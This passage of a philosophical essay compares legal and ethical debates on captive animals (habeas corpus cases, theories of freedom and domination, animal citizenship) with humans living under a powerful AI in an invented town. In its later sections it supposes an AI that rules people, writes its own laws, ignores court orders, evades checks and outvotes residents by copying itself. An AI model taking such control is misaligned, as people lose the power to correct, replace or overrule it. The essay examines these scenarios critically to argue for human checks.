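It doesn't show that an elephant qualifies, though. Ackerman replies that women and enslaved people had always been persons, and that the law had wrongly treated some of them as property. DiFiore's majority calls the comparison with elephants "odious." Wilson opens his dissent with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man whom the Bronx Zoo displayed in its monkey house in 1906, and warns against equating the suffering of animals with that of enslaved people. He argues only that a captive's legal status hasn't always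 stopped a judge from examining the captivity.

### A different cage

The majority also held that habeas corpus is for people entitled to immediate release, and that sending Happy to a sanctuary would only swap one confinement for another. The dissenters replied that courts have often used the writ to transfer custody. In 1724, for example, English judges moved ten-year-old Frances Howland from one guardian to another, although she was "very unwilling" to go.

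Rivera adds that Happy can't simply walk out into the Bronx because humans took her from her herd and kept her for half a century. If her dependence on her keepers rules out a remedy, they benefit from having made her dependent.

The Howland case also shows a risk in letting others speak for a captive, since nobody knows whether Happy wanted to move. The zoo said that even short moves within its grounds had distressed her, while the Project's experts described elephants in general and didn't assess Happy's own circumstances. That conflict seems a good reason to hold a hearing, as Wilson wanted.

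### Whose job is it to change the law?

The other common reason courts refuse is that they think only a legislature should make such a large change. DiFiore's majority feared that a win for Happy would lead to a flood of cases about farm animals, laboratory animals and pets. Wilson answers that Somerset's case produced no flood. In the following year, only two enslaved people in England gained their freedom in habeas proceedings, both through settlements.

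Wilson's answer is only partly reassuring. A ruling based on intelligence would raise the question of whether pigs qualify too, and his reply that domestication suits animals to confinement is unconvincing for a sow that can't turn around. But a principle isn't wrong just because it would be inconvenient for farmers.

Colorado's Supreme Court was just as cautious in January 2025, when it ruled 6–0 against five elderly elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Elephants Aren’t People and Can’t Sue to Leave a Zoo*. The court said that counting animals as persons would be a "monumental change in the law" that legislators would have made explicit, according to Nonprofit Issues' *Animals Lose Again, Denied Standing to Sue for Rights*. ArcaMax reports that the justices also considered the confinement legal even if the elephants were persons, because the law lets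 zoos keep animals "in exactly the manner the Zoo is doing." Holt (2026) announced in October 2026 that Kimba, one of the five, had died, in *The NhRP's Statement on the Passing of Kimba the Elephant*.

Judges can defer to each other as well as to legislators. In Michigan, the trial court rejected, without a hearing, a case brought on behalf of seven chimpanzees. The appeals court said that only the state's Supreme Court could change the common law. The Supreme Court then declined to consider the case, so no Michigan court ever heard evidence about the chimpanzees. Welch noted in dissent that the legislature could still act.

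One American case was apparently still undecided in early December. Ladao (2026), in *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants*, reports that the Hawaiʻi Supreme Court heard arguments in November about Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo. They have spent decades in a 1.5-acre enclosure, according to McKay (2026), in *Hawaii’s Highest Court Agrees To Hear Elephants’ Bid for Freedom*. Fahey (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey*, supports the elephants. As a New York judge in 2018, he agreed not to hear Tommy and Kiko's appeal but wrote that courts would eventually have to face the question.

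### Animals that did better abroad

In December 2014, an Argentine court described Sandra, an orangutan at the Buenos Aires zoo, as a nonhuman subject of rights. The ruling did not free her, although journalists reported that it had. In 2015, another judge, using a procedure other than habeas corpus, called her a nonhuman person and ordered the city to improve her living conditions. She moved to a sanctuary in Florida in 2019.

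The clearest success for habeas corpus was the case of Cecilia, a chimpanzee living alone in a zoo in Mendoza, Argentina. In November 2016, a judge granted the writ and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil, where she arrived the next year. A Colombian court did the same for a bear named Chucho in 2017. Wilson cites that ruling in his dissent but doesn't mention that other judges overturned it within weeks. Colombia's Constitutional Court also ruled against Chucho in 2020, and he stayed in his zoo.

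A librarian in Ecuador had kept Estrellita, a woolly monkey, at home for 18 years when the authorities seized Estrellita in 2019 and put her in a zoo. The librarian applied for habeas corpus to get her back, but Estrellita had already died, about a month after the seizure. In 2022, Ecuador's Constitutional Court held that wild animals have rights of their own. It found that the librarian had violated Estrellita's rights by keeping a wild monkey in a private home, and that the authorities had violated them by moving her without first considering her needs. The court ordered officials to draw up better rules, which could help other monkeys.

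Pakistan's Islamabad High Court ruled in May 2020 that animals have natural rights, and ordered that Kaavan, an elephant living alone in the city's zoo, go to a sanctuary. Charities organized his flight to Cambodia that November. In July, before he left, handlers trying to move two lions from the same zoo lit a fire in their enclosure, and both died.

### Could people sue an AI?

The usual ground for refusal would not apply to humans. The retired engineer in Ashcombe can bear duties, sign contracts and tell a lawyer what she wants. Welch describes Bruno, a chimpanzee in a laboratory cage who had learned some sign language and who answered a question about his name by signing KEY OUT. The researcher was sure that Bruno was asking to leave and may well have been right, but the engineer's request would not need interpreting.

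That advantage depends on who writes the law. The majority in Happy's case said the writ protects humans "because they are humans," which Rivera calls circular. An AI that wrote the law could say that liberty belongs to AIs because they are AIs. It could also revive the duties argument by choosing duties that no human could perform, such as checking every contract in the country for errors.

Even with the right to sue, people would need several other things to get a remedy:

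- *Standing.* The law must let the captive, or someone acting for the captive, bring the case. The application also has to reach the judge. An Englishwoman named Jane Taylor, whose husband had boarded up the windows, got help by passing letters through a hole in one of them. Ashcombe's AI handles all the mail.
- *A neutral judge.* Every judge in the animal cases belonged to the keepers' species. They weren't necessarily biased, but the majority in Happy's case openly worried about the effects on farming and pet ownership. An AI judging another AI might worry about its own position in the same way.
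- *Evidence.* The people who knew Happy best worked for the zoo. Ashcombe's residents could testify for themselves, but the court, like the inspectors, couldn't simply trust the AI's records.
- *Somewhere to go.* A California sanctuary had offered to take Happy for free. Humans can lack such a place too. In 2008, an American judge ordered the release of 17 Uyghur men from Guantánamo Bay, where the government no longer claimed that they were enemies. They couldn't safely return to China, and an appeals court wouldn't let them into the United States. The last three left for Slovakia at the end of 2013.
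- *Enforcement.* Someone must be able to make the keeper obey. The zoos holding Sandra, Cecilia and Kaavan belonged to governments that were willing to carry out a court's order.

Blackstone's account suggests why a neutral judge might be the hardest of these to secure. A jailer had to answer to the king, who was more powerful than any jailer. The writ was much less effective when the king himself had ordered the imprisonment. In 1627, Charles I imprisoned five knights who had refused to lend him money. Their jailers told the court only that the king had ordered it, and the judges sent the knights back to prison.

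A neutral judge would also need a law that the AI hadn't written. Under the Colorado court's reasoning, an AI could make any confinement lawful by passing a rule that allowed it. Wilson's approach would be better, since he would let a judge find a confinement unjust even when it was legal. But he would also weigh the captive's interest in liberty against the value of the confinement to the keeper and to society. That weighing helps Happy, because the Bronx Zoo had already decided to phase out its elephants, but it could hurt people whose AI had much to gain from keeping them. The judge shouldn't count the AI's gain as a reason to hold anyone.

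Then the AI would have to obey. In 1861, early in the American Civil War, Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the army to produce John Merryman, a prisoner at a fort in Baltimore. The commander refused, and when Taney sent a marshal to arrest him for contempt, the marshal couldn't get past the gate. Ashcombe's court couldn't jail the AI for contempt, and it would be in a similar position to Taney's if the AI ran the police, the gates and the trains.

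Some of the enforcement could be built into the town. England's Habeas Corpus Act of 1679 gave jailers between three and 20 days to produce a prisoner, depending on the distance, and made those who refused pay the prisoner £100. Ashcombe could have gates that opened automatically if the AI didn't justify a detention within three days, with locks that the AI couldn't control. People outside the town would have to maintain the gates and locks.

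The writ still wouldn't address most of the residents' complaints. The engineer couldn't use it to move the flood wall, because the wall isn't detaining her. If the AI stopped her from leaving town, a judge could order it to let her go, but that order wouldn't protect her neighbors on the east bank from flooding.

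## Is being kept a wrong even when the keeper is kind?

A court could help a resident of Ashcombe whom the AI had locked up. But most residents aren't locked up, and many are happy. If the AI still wrongs them by keeping them, the reason must be something other than bad treatment. Philosophers disagree about whether captivity wrongs well-treated animals.

### Gymnasts and show jumpers

Cochrane (2009), in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, argues that in most cases it doesn't:

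1. Freedom is good for someone in itself only if it makes that individual's own life go better, whatever else it brings.
2. It does this for beings that can form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life.
3. Most animals have desires and act on them, but they can't step back and plan a life.
4. So freedom matters to most animals only as a means to other things, such as comfort or company.

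Cochrane compares a horse bred and trained for show jumping with a child bred and trained for gymnastics. Even if nobody hurts the child, choosing her life for her harms her. The horse could never have chosen a life, so if it is comfortable and has company, it is hard to say what it has lost. He also imagines a slave whose upbringing has left her wanting only to serve her master. She gets everything she wants, but most people think she would be better off free.

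Cochrane would still object to some zoos, because he thinks confinement often makes animals suffer, especially large, roaming ones such as polar bears. As a precaution, he would also ban keeping great apes, whales and dolphins, because they might be able to plan their lives.

Browning and Veit (2021), in *Freedom and Animal Welfare*, want data instead of intuitions about whether freedom makes animals feel better. Wild animals are less free than they look, because predators and rivals limit where they can go. An elephant that wants a mud bath in the dry season may find no mud, while a zoo could provide some. Monkeys do seem to like control. When given a light switch, they turned dim lights up and bright lights down, though perhaps they just preferred medium light.

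Browning and Veit suggest testing whether freedom itself matters by comparing wild and captive animals that have similar resources. This would be hard to arrange, since an animal given the food and veterinary care of a zoo would barely count as wild. They also accept that even if zoo animals felt fine, it might still be wrong to keep them.

In *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom*, Schmidt (2015) thinks freedom should guide keepers even if it is only a means to other things, because they can't know in advance what an animal will want. He describes a street dog in Santiago, Chile, that had a family to feed him but came and went as he pleased. The dog visited neighbors, walked Schmidt home and barked at passing cars. A keeper listing the dog's needs would probably not have included barking at cars. This argument is weaker when the keeper is an AI that knows people very well and can ask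 them what they want.

The philosopher Lori Gruen thinks captivity can wrong even a comfortable animal. In *The Ethics of Captivity*, Gruen (2011) defines a captive as a normally functioning adult whom others confine and control, and who relies on them for basic needs. Many animals store food, make and break alliances, and choose their companions, though they may not have life plans. Gruen thinks this self-direction is valuable in itself. She also considers it domination to make animals perform, like the circus bear in her essay that pushes a toy baby carriage in a frilly apron, even if they don't suffer.

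Cochrane could reply that a dog in a good home directs much of its own day too. Gruen gives a milder example, which may be her best, in Marshall's interview with her, *philosophy of captivity*. Cats may live longer if their owners keep them indoors, but they lose the chance to go where they like. It is hard to say whether that wrongs a cat that seems content. *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* argues against Cochrane that any animal capable of agency has an interest in being free.

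There is less room for disagreement about humans. Cochrane's defense of good zoos depends on the claim that most animals can't plan their lives, but most human adults can. That reasoning therefore permits keeping a contented horse but makes it wrong to keep a contented person. Cochrane says explicitly that people who can plan their lives have an interest in not being dominated, however pleasant those lives are.

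Browning and Veit are less sure that human welfare requires autonomy. They mention Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Slaughterhouse-Five*, in which aliens put a human couple on display. To keep the couple busy, the aliens give them a large investment to manage back on Earth, and the couple enjoy the work. Like Nozick's machine, the story suggests that a life can lack something even if it feels good. Anyone who denies this would still need to explain why it is permissible for the aliens to keep the couple.

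An AI might claim that humans don't plan their lives, at least by its standards, and it would have a motive to think so. Huxiu's essay on domestication describes an experiment by the psychologists Steve Loughnan and Brock Bastian. People who heard that an animal would soon go to slaughter rated its intelligence and capacity for pain lower than people who heard that it would stay in its pasture. But Cochrane's argument applies even to people who plan badly, such as a woman who has changed careers four times and regrets three of them, because they still run their own lives.

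### The master who leaves you alone

In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow starts from a remark attributed to Minsky that humans will be lucky if AI keeps them as pets, and argues that even this outcome would be slavery.

He relies on Philip Pettit's *republican* theory of freedom. Pettit thinks a slave is unfree even if her master always leaves her alone, because he could step in whenever he liked. On a more familiar theory, she would count as free, since people are free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want. *Digital Domination* (2025) adds that she will probably adapt her behavior to suit her master, so he can control her without ever interfering.

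In Pettit's theory, one party *dominates* another to the extent that three things are true:

1. It is able to interfere with the other.
2. It can do so arbitrarily, meaning that nothing forces it to respect the other's interests as the other sees them.
3. Its power covers choices that the other could otherwise make.

The second condition explains why laws needn't make people unfree. A tax is arbitrary if a king can set it as he pleases, but not if citizens can challenge it and vote it down.

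Sparrow argues that a superintelligent AI would dominate people because it could interfere in their lives as it liked and they couldn't stop it. He concludes that they would be unfree even if it never did anything unkind. He considers three replies.

Sparrow argues that an AI that acted only in people's interests would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. Interference for someone's own good is compatible with freedom only if that person can contest it. Ashcombe's retired engineer can write to the AI about the flood wall, but she can't make it reconsider.

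Under one proposal, a superintelligent AI would ask humans what they wanted and then carry it out. Sparrow thinks "there is something in this," since people already use AI to pursue their own goals. But a government leaves its citizens free only if it listens to them and they can stop it when it fails to convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it. People couldn't overthrow a superintelligence, so it would consult them only for as long as it chose to.

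Sparrow argues that an AI would dominate people even if its makers built it to want only to serve human interests, because it could still harm people if it did want to. He admits that applying the idea of domination to this case stretches ordinary ideas about freedom. To leave people free, the AI would have to be unable to act against them, presumably because it couldn't even want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit, or that a machine with one would really be an agent. Fixing its goals forever would also be dangerous if its makers had described human interests slightly wrongly.

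Pettit proposes a simple sign of freedom, the *eyeball test*. Free citizens can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery, even if one is much richer. Sparrow remarks that an AI is unlikely to have eyeballs, and that looking into its security cameras wouldn't reassure anyone. People would have a strong incentive to please it, as dogs please whoever feeds them. By her eleventh letter, the engineer might be praising the AI's hospital to win its favor before she mentions the river.

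The test can miss domination, though, because it depends on what people know and feel. A child who grew up with a gentle AI might wave cheerfully at the camera even though the AI had just as much power over her.

Sparrow concludes that people have a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. He allows that they might sometimes be right to accept life as an AI's pets, but he wants them to recognize what they would give up.

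### Does unused power matter?

In *Freedom, AI and God*, a reply to Sparrow, Luck (2025) suggests that domination by a friendly AI "might not be so bad." Many believers think God has this kind of power and could interfere with anyone at any moment, yet they don't feel like slaves. But they usually also think that God is perfectly good by nature, which nobody could promise about a machine. Some critics of religion object to the power itself, which the writer Christopher Hitchens called a "celestial dictatorship."

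One could also resist Sparrow's conclusion by defining domination differently. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) defines it as using power over people for one's own ends, without regard for their idea of a good life. By this definition, a kind AI that only helped people would not dominate them. But the kind slave owner might not dominate his slave either, and changing the definition gives the slave no more protection if the owner changes his mind.

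The philosopher Matthew Kramer objects to Pettit's theory itself. He imagines a giant, stronger and cleverer than everyone in his community, who could rule it but prefers to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks that if the giant is very unlikely ever to come down, his neighbors are about as free as they would be without him. On this view, freedom depends on how likely interference is.

Even on Kramer's view, a friendly AI would have to be extremely reliable. If the chance that it turns on people is $p$ each year, the chance that it does so within $n$ years is

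$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With a 1% chance each year, people would face a risk of about 40% over 50 years. At 0.1%, the risk would still be about 5%.

If $p$ were zero, Sparrow's position would be harder to accept. He would still say the AI dominated people, but nearly everyone would rather live under an AI that was certain never to harm them than under one that might, so domination can't be all that matters about a keeper.

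Kramer's giant is also a poor model for Ashcombe's AI, which uses its power every day and has already chosen where the flood wall goes. The engineer can object to that without claiming that unused power makes people unfree.

### Living with the powerful

People already live under powers they can't resist. Costa Rica has had no army since 1948, and a larger country could invade it. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that Pettit's kind of freedom is impossible, because enough of a person's fellow citizens could always band together against them. If all these people are unfree, becoming unfree under an AI sounds less alarming.

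But human power depends on the cooperation of other people, who can refuse. During the Moscow coup of August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. An invader of Costa Rica would also need obedient soldiers and would have to consider how other countries might react. A single AI that ran its own machines and had no rivals would face neither problem.

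Pettit's phrase "to the extent that" also allows for degrees. An AI that ran only the trains would dominate people less than one that also ran the farms, the courts and the police. It would dominate them less still if they could replace it. Sparrow treats a superintelligence's power as complete because he assumes it could defeat any attempt to limit it. He calls this assumption "an article of faith" among people who write about superintelligence, but his own argument depends on it as much as theirs do.

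Institutions can protect people who are helpless on their own. A patient under anesthetic can't resist the surgeon, but nurses can intervene and a court can punish the surgeon afterward. To check an AI in the same way, someone would need enough power to stop it. Several AIs under separate control might watch each other, but then several AIs would have power over people. The checks would have to exist before any AI became too powerful for them to stop, because after that it would obey them only if it chose to.

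If such checks are possible, Sparrow's argument rules out an AI that nobody can stop, but not every AI that is cleverer than people. If they aren't possible, the case for halting research is much stronger.

People might still choose an unstoppable keeper for its benefits. Cochrane accepts that autonomous people can let others make decisions for them, as a monk does when he obeys his abbot. But the monk can leave the monastery. A town that permanently handed itself over to such a keeper would also bind the residents who voted against the decision.

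### Did dogs do well out of it?

Huxiu's essay also quotes a more cheerful viral post. According to the post, dogs came across what was, to them, a superintelligence about 20,000 years ago. They now live among marvels and beings they can't understand, and those beings look after their every need. There are about a billion dogs, most are fairly happy, and hardly any have to work.

A family dog with regular meals, a vet and a warm bed probably has an easier life than most wolves. Dogs also vastly outnumber wolves, but a large population isn't evidence of a good life. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, most of them on farms.

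The post also leaves out most dogs. By common estimates, about three quarters of the world's dogs roam freely, and many have no owner. Manabi Paul and colleagues followed 364 puppies born on the streets in West Bengal, India. Only 19% survived to seven months, and humans contributed to 63% of the deaths. American shelters killed about 334,000 dogs in 2024, by the ASPCA's count. The same year, Turkey ordered its towns to round up millions of strays and allowed the towns to kill those that were sick or aggressive.

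People also bred dogs to suit themselves, sometimes in ways that impaired the dogs' breathing. The ancient wolves whose descendants became pets did well in one sense, but people wiped out the wolves of Britain and of most of the United States. Horses also lived alongside a more intelligent species. Huxiu reports that the United States had more than 26 million working horses and mules in 1915 and only 3 million by 1960, after engines had replaced them.

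Even if being kept does not wrong a pampered dog, that would be weak evidence that it does not wrong a human. Schmidt doubts that animals care about power their keepers hold but never use. A dog also has no career or political cause for its owner to overrule, while a person kept in the same comfort could still want both.

Kind owners can also change their minds about what is best. The historian Hilda Kean estimates that Londoners had about 400,000 cats and dogs put down in the first week of the Second World War, before any bombs had fallen on the city. The government hadn't ordered it. Many owners feared air raids and food shortages and thought killing their pets was the kindest thing to do.

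## What does human self-government require that animal care leaves out?

London's pets had no say in whether they would face the bombs. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, who want sanctuary animals to help shape the places they live in, think animals should have a say in much larger matters too. Their 2011 book *Zoopolis* starts from the view that humans may not kill or exploit any animal that can feel. It then gives animals political rights, which depend on how they live with humans:

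- *Domesticated animals*, such as dogs and cows, would be citizens of the same society as humans.
- *Wild animals* would have sovereignty over their own territory, much as a foreign nation does.
- *Untamed animals that live among humans*, such as pigeons and rats, would be *denizens*. They would have a secure right to live there, but not the benefits and duties of citizens.

No other theory applies political ideas to the treatment of animals as extensively. Whatever animals still can't have under it is therefore a good guide to what humans would need from an AI besides care.

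### Two oxen in Vermont

*Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship* (Kymlicka and Donaldson, 2014) compares domesticated animals to people whom a society brought in as slaves or indentured laborers. Justice required making freed slaves full members of the society they already lived in, not sending them back to Africa. Humans likewise brought cows and dogs into their society, and so owe them membership as well as the care that Clare Palmer calls for. Citizen animals would get health care, rescue from fires and floods, and retirement after a working life. They would also have duties. Dogs would have to learn not to bite people, and sheep might keep the grass short around solar panels, if that suited them.

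The main example is a pair of oxen named Bill and Lou, who plowed fields at Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years. After Lou injured his leg, Bill wouldn't work with a new partner. The college decided to kill them both and serve them as hamburgers in its cafeteria. A sanctuary offered to take them for free, but the college refused, because retired oxen would go on eating and emitting greenhouse gases without replacing a tractor. It also claimed the move would be too stressful for them.

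The oxen couldn't answer this, so they needed someone to speak for them. *Dependent agency*, an idea from disability studies, means pursuing one's own good with the help of a trusted interpreter. Suppose a woman with a severe intellectual disability doesn't speak. Her sister notices that she tenses up when a certain carer arrives and relaxes in the swimming pool. The sister tells the care home, which changes the carer and arranges more swimming. The sister then watches how the woman responds, because she may have misread her.

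Kymlicka and Donaldson interpret Bill's refusal as a wish to retire with Lou. Bill may only have disliked the new ox, but the college could have found out by opening the gate to the meadow each morning and letting him choose. Kymlicka and Donaldson also want people to ask whether domesticated animals would rather live with humans at all. They expect that most horses would spend less time with people if they could, and that many dogs would spend more.

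The weakness of dependent agency is that whoever interprets the animal's preferences may have an interest in the answer. A college that already plans to slaughter an ox for hamburger meat isn't well placed to judge whether the ox would mind being moved.

### Gazelles and Hondurans

Sovereignty for wild animals would stop humans from taking over more of their habitat, but it would also limit how much humans could help them. The philosophers Alasdair Cochrane and Oscar Horta object that so many wild animals starve or get eaten that their communities look like failed states. Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013), in *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, answer that some Latin American and African countries have almost 100 times the murder rate of some East Asian ones, yet nobody thinks Japan may take over Honduras to make it safer. Hondurans have an interest in running their own country, which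 includes "the freedom to make mistakes."

The comparison works better for people than for gazelles. Hondurans can weigh the safety that Japanese intervention might bring against their independence, while a gazelle chased by a lion would presumably welcome the intervention. Donaldson and Kymlicka would allow small rescues and help against a plague. But they argue that ending predation altogether would mean keeping each species separate, which would turn nature into a zoo.

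### What an ox can't do

Ladwig (2015), in *Animal Rights*, agrees that domesticated animals should be members of a state, which would have to protect them and count their interests. But he argues that they have no interest in taking part in its politics, because they can't understand what a political community is. A dog's world hardly extends beyond its household and a few acquaintances. It may change a neighborhood without meaning to, by getting its owner to talk to strangers in the park.

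Kymlicka and Donaldson point out that small children and people with severe cognitive disabilities can't debate laws either, and that a reasoning test for citizenship would exclude them. Ladwig partly agrees. He thinks people with advanced dementia, for example, remain equal members of society but can't act as citizens in the full sense. That description seems right, but it would be a poor excuse for ignoring what such people can express.

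The political theorist Rainer Bauböck, in *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?*, raises a problem of scale for the idea that humans and domesticated animals can share power. Donaldson and Kymlicka's *Political Animals* imagines them doing so in an *agora*, a small community where everyone meets face to face. In a sanctuary, people might build a larger pond because of how the animals use the old one. But national politicians make the laws that decide what a sanctuary may do, and animals can't take part in making those laws. Bauböck argues that citizens are political equals because they write the laws together, which humans can't do with animals. He adds that being a denizen isn't enough for humans unless it leads to citizenship, since denizens live under a government they had no part in authorizing.

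In *Politics with Animals*, Cavalieri doubts that the conditions for shared politics exist while China has a 26-story pig farm that can send a million animals a year to slaughter. She would rather support animals that escape or fight back. Bauböck replies that animals' lives will improve only if a majority of human voters want them to, which shows that humans make the rules.

Animals have a kind of politics among themselves. Donaldson and Kymlicka describe a troop of olive baboons whose dominant males died of tuberculosis. The survivors became more tolerant, young males who joined later learned to behave the same way, and the change outlasted all the baboons who started it. But as far as anyone knows, the baboons didn't propose the change or argue against it, and they couldn't have voted to reverse it.

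### The same rulebook twice

Humans can do all of those things. Suppose Ashcombe's AI writes an excellent charter for the town, covering everything from medical consent to noise at night. In Fernhill, another invented town, the residents write the same charter after two years of quarreling. On the first day, an inspector comparing how the two towns treated people would find no difference.

Fernhill's residents can amend their charter, for example to let 16-year-olds refuse medical treatment, and they can vote out officials who ignore it. They can also settle what it means where it is unclear, such as whether a promise of privacy stops parents from reading their children's messages. Ashcombe's residents can only ask the AI for a change. They can't vote it out, and it decides what the charter means.

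A standard of care sets out how a keeper should treat those it keeps. However generous the standard is, they neither write it nor decide whether the keeper has met it. An AI could add political participation to its list of freedoms, but it could also delete that line later. If the residents could stop it from doing so, the list would no longer be just a standard of care but a constitution.

People also need to argue about what a good life is, because argument changes what they want. A keeper that gave the British of 1950 what most of them wanted would have kept sex between men illegal. Campaigners spent years changing people's minds, and in 1967 Parliament legalized it in England and Wales for men over 21. An AI might have seen much sooner that the law was cruel and could have spared thousands of men from prosecution, so leaving such questions to the public can harm people. But the AI could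 have joined the argument instead of imposing the change, and people who had been persuaded would have had less reason to bring the law back.

### Not ready yet

In GBS Schweiz's *Will Kymlicka on Animal Co-Citizens*, Kymlicka mentions guardianship and trusteeship as ways of representing children, people with cognitive disabilities and future generations. Powerful countries have used the same words to describe their rule over adults who could speak for themselves.

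In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce adults only to prevent harm to others. He made an exception for "barbarians," whom a despot could rule if he aimed to improve them and succeeded. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill warned that one people might keep another as "a human cattle farm," but he still thought "a vigorous despotism" was the best training for some peoples. He was not a neutral judge of which peoples needed a despot, since he had worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which ruled much of India until 1858.

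British rule in India did poorly on Mill's own test. In 1951, four years after independence, fewer than one in five Indians could read, according to that year's census. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed perhaps three million people, and India has had no famine on that scale since independence.

The Cherokees had already done most of what a guardian could ask. In their complaint to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Cherokee Nation v. State of Georgia* (1831), they said they had a constitution, a legislature, courts, schools and churches, and had replaced hunting with farming and trades. Georgia nevertheless passed laws to abolish their government and divide up their territory. When they asked President Andrew Jackson for the protection promised in their treaties, he said he had no power to provide it.

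In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia*, Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that the Cherokees were capable of governing themselves. But he described Indian tribes as "domestic dependent nations" whose relation to the United States was like "that of a ward to his guardian," and he held that the Cherokees couldn't bring the case because they weren't a foreign state. The next year, in a different case, the Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Even so, in 1838 federal troops began forcing about 16,000 Cherokees west, and by a common estimate 4,000 died. Proving that they could govern themselves hadn't helped the Cherokees, because citizens of the United States, their guardian, wanted their land.

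After the Second World War, the United Nations tried to hold guardian countries accountable. Its trusteeship system covered 11 territories, most of them once German colonies, and the UN Charter required the countries in charge to prepare them for self-government or independence. A Trusteeship Council read annual reports, sent visiting missions and accepted petitions from the inhabitants. The system could work well when it had a deadline. Italy took charge of Somaliland in 1950 with a ten-year deadline, and the territory became independent on time.

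But people can have the right to petition without any power to decide. The United States tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, which it held in trust. In 1954, after fallout from one test had burned and sickened islanders, a group of Marshallese petitioned the UN Trusteeship Council to stop the tests. The Council urged the United States to take precautions, but the tests continued until 1958.

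The UN General Assembly (1960) declared that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence," and called for immediate steps to transfer all powers to dependent peoples, without conditions. Eighty-nine countries voted in favor and none against, though nine abstained, including Britain, France and the United States.

Preparation for self-government still mattered. When the Congo became independent in June 1960, it had at most a few dozen university graduates. Its army mutinied within days, and a province broke away with Belgian help. Belgium had ruled the Congo for half a century and kept Congolese people out of senior posts, so it had caused the unreadiness that a defender of guardianship could cite as a reason for Belgium to have stayed longer.

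### What if the AI really does know better?

Colonial officials were usually wrong to think themselves superior, but an advanced AI would be right to think at least its abilities were. It could predict floods and design medicines better than any government. Guardianship is also sometimes justified. Parents make most decisions for a four-year-old, and relatives may have to decide for someone with advanced dementia.

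A four-year-old has a guardian because she can't manage alone, not just because her mother would do better. If guardianship only required that someone else were more capable, a man whose sister was better with money would lose control of his bank account. Adults only have to be good enough at running their own affairs to keep control of them, and creating a cleverer machine doesn't make them any worse at it.

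How well people need to govern themselves depends on the dangers they face. If anyone could make a deadly virus at home, a society might not survive without an AI's help. That would be a reason to give the AI particular jobs that people could later take back, much as many countries let a central bank set interest rates.

Knowing the facts also doesn't settle what to do. The AI might know exactly how many homes a wall on the east bank would protect, and that building it would destroy the old cemetery. But it can't measure in the same way how much the cemetery should matter, and people whose parents are buried there may disagree about that. If there is a correct answer and the AI has found it, it should explain its reasons but not impose the answer, just as a doctor who is right that her patient should stop drinking still may not take away his alcohol.

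Children and people with dementia would need guardians in Ashcombe too. Dependent agency suits them, and an AI might help by noticing patterns that a tired relative misses. But the interpreter should be someone they trust, and someone other than the AI should be able to replace a bad interpreter. The law has moved toward giving even these groups more say, so it would be strange to give healthy adults less. Kymlicka and Donaldson cite UN conventions of 1989 and 2006 that give children and people with disabilities rights to participation as well as protection.

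### Wards, fellow citizens or neighbors

Humans could live beside an advanced AI in at least three ways:

| Arrangement | What it demands | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| *Wards.* The AI governs people for their own good | A published standard, an outside supervisor and a fixed end date | The AI may decide that people are never ready |
| *Citizens of a shared polity.* Humans and AIs make the laws together | Fair voting rules, laws that people can follow, and a way to remove any official, human or AI | AIs could outvote or outargue everyone |
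| *A separate sovereign people.* Humans govern themselves on their own territory | Enough land, water and energy, and a treaty that both sides helped to write | Perhaps nobody can make the AI respect the border |

It might be acceptable for an AI to treat humans as wards for a while, as strict rules might be in a refugee camp. The example of Somaliland suggests setting the end date at the start, and someone other than the AI would have to enforce it.

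Even deciding who gets a vote is hard in a shared polity. If each copy of an AI had one, Ashcombe's AI could outvote all 10,000 residents by making 10,001 copies of itself. Denying AIs the vote would solve that problem, but if they were conscious, humans might be creating a lower caste of their own. The town could have two chambers, one for humans and one for AIs, and require both to agree to any new law. Each could then block the other, which would favor whoever was happy with the existing rules.

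Even with fair votes, people could lose their influence. An AI that talked to every voter every day might win every referendum without breaking a rule. Laws could also become so complicated that only AIs understood them. Humans would then be like the sanctuary animals Bauböck describes, who have a real say about their pond but not about anything larger.

As a separate people, humans would depend less on the AI's judgment and more on its restraint. The AI would have to let them govern badly, and even die of diseases it could cure if they refused its medicine. It would also have to keep its pollution and waste heat from ruining their land. Donaldson and Kymlicka note that countries normally intervene in each other's affairs only for something as serious as genocide. A similar rule might suit an AI, but the AI shouldn't be the only judge of when a situation was that serious. People persecuted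 by their government would also need the right to leave.

The history of the Cherokees shows that a border can fail when it depends on the stronger side's promises. Unlike wild animals, humans could negotiate the treaty and complain as soon as the AI broke it, but they would still need some power of their own to make the AI listen.

The last two arrangements can be combined. Donaldson and Kymlicka distinguish sharing a society from sharing a place, and humans and an AI might share a river but have separate governments. Ashcombe could then make its own laws, hire the AI to run the hospital and dismiss it if the hospital got worse. A joint council in which each side had an equal say could manage the river. The retired engineer would still have to persuade her neighbors that the flood wall is in the wrong place, and she might lose the vote.
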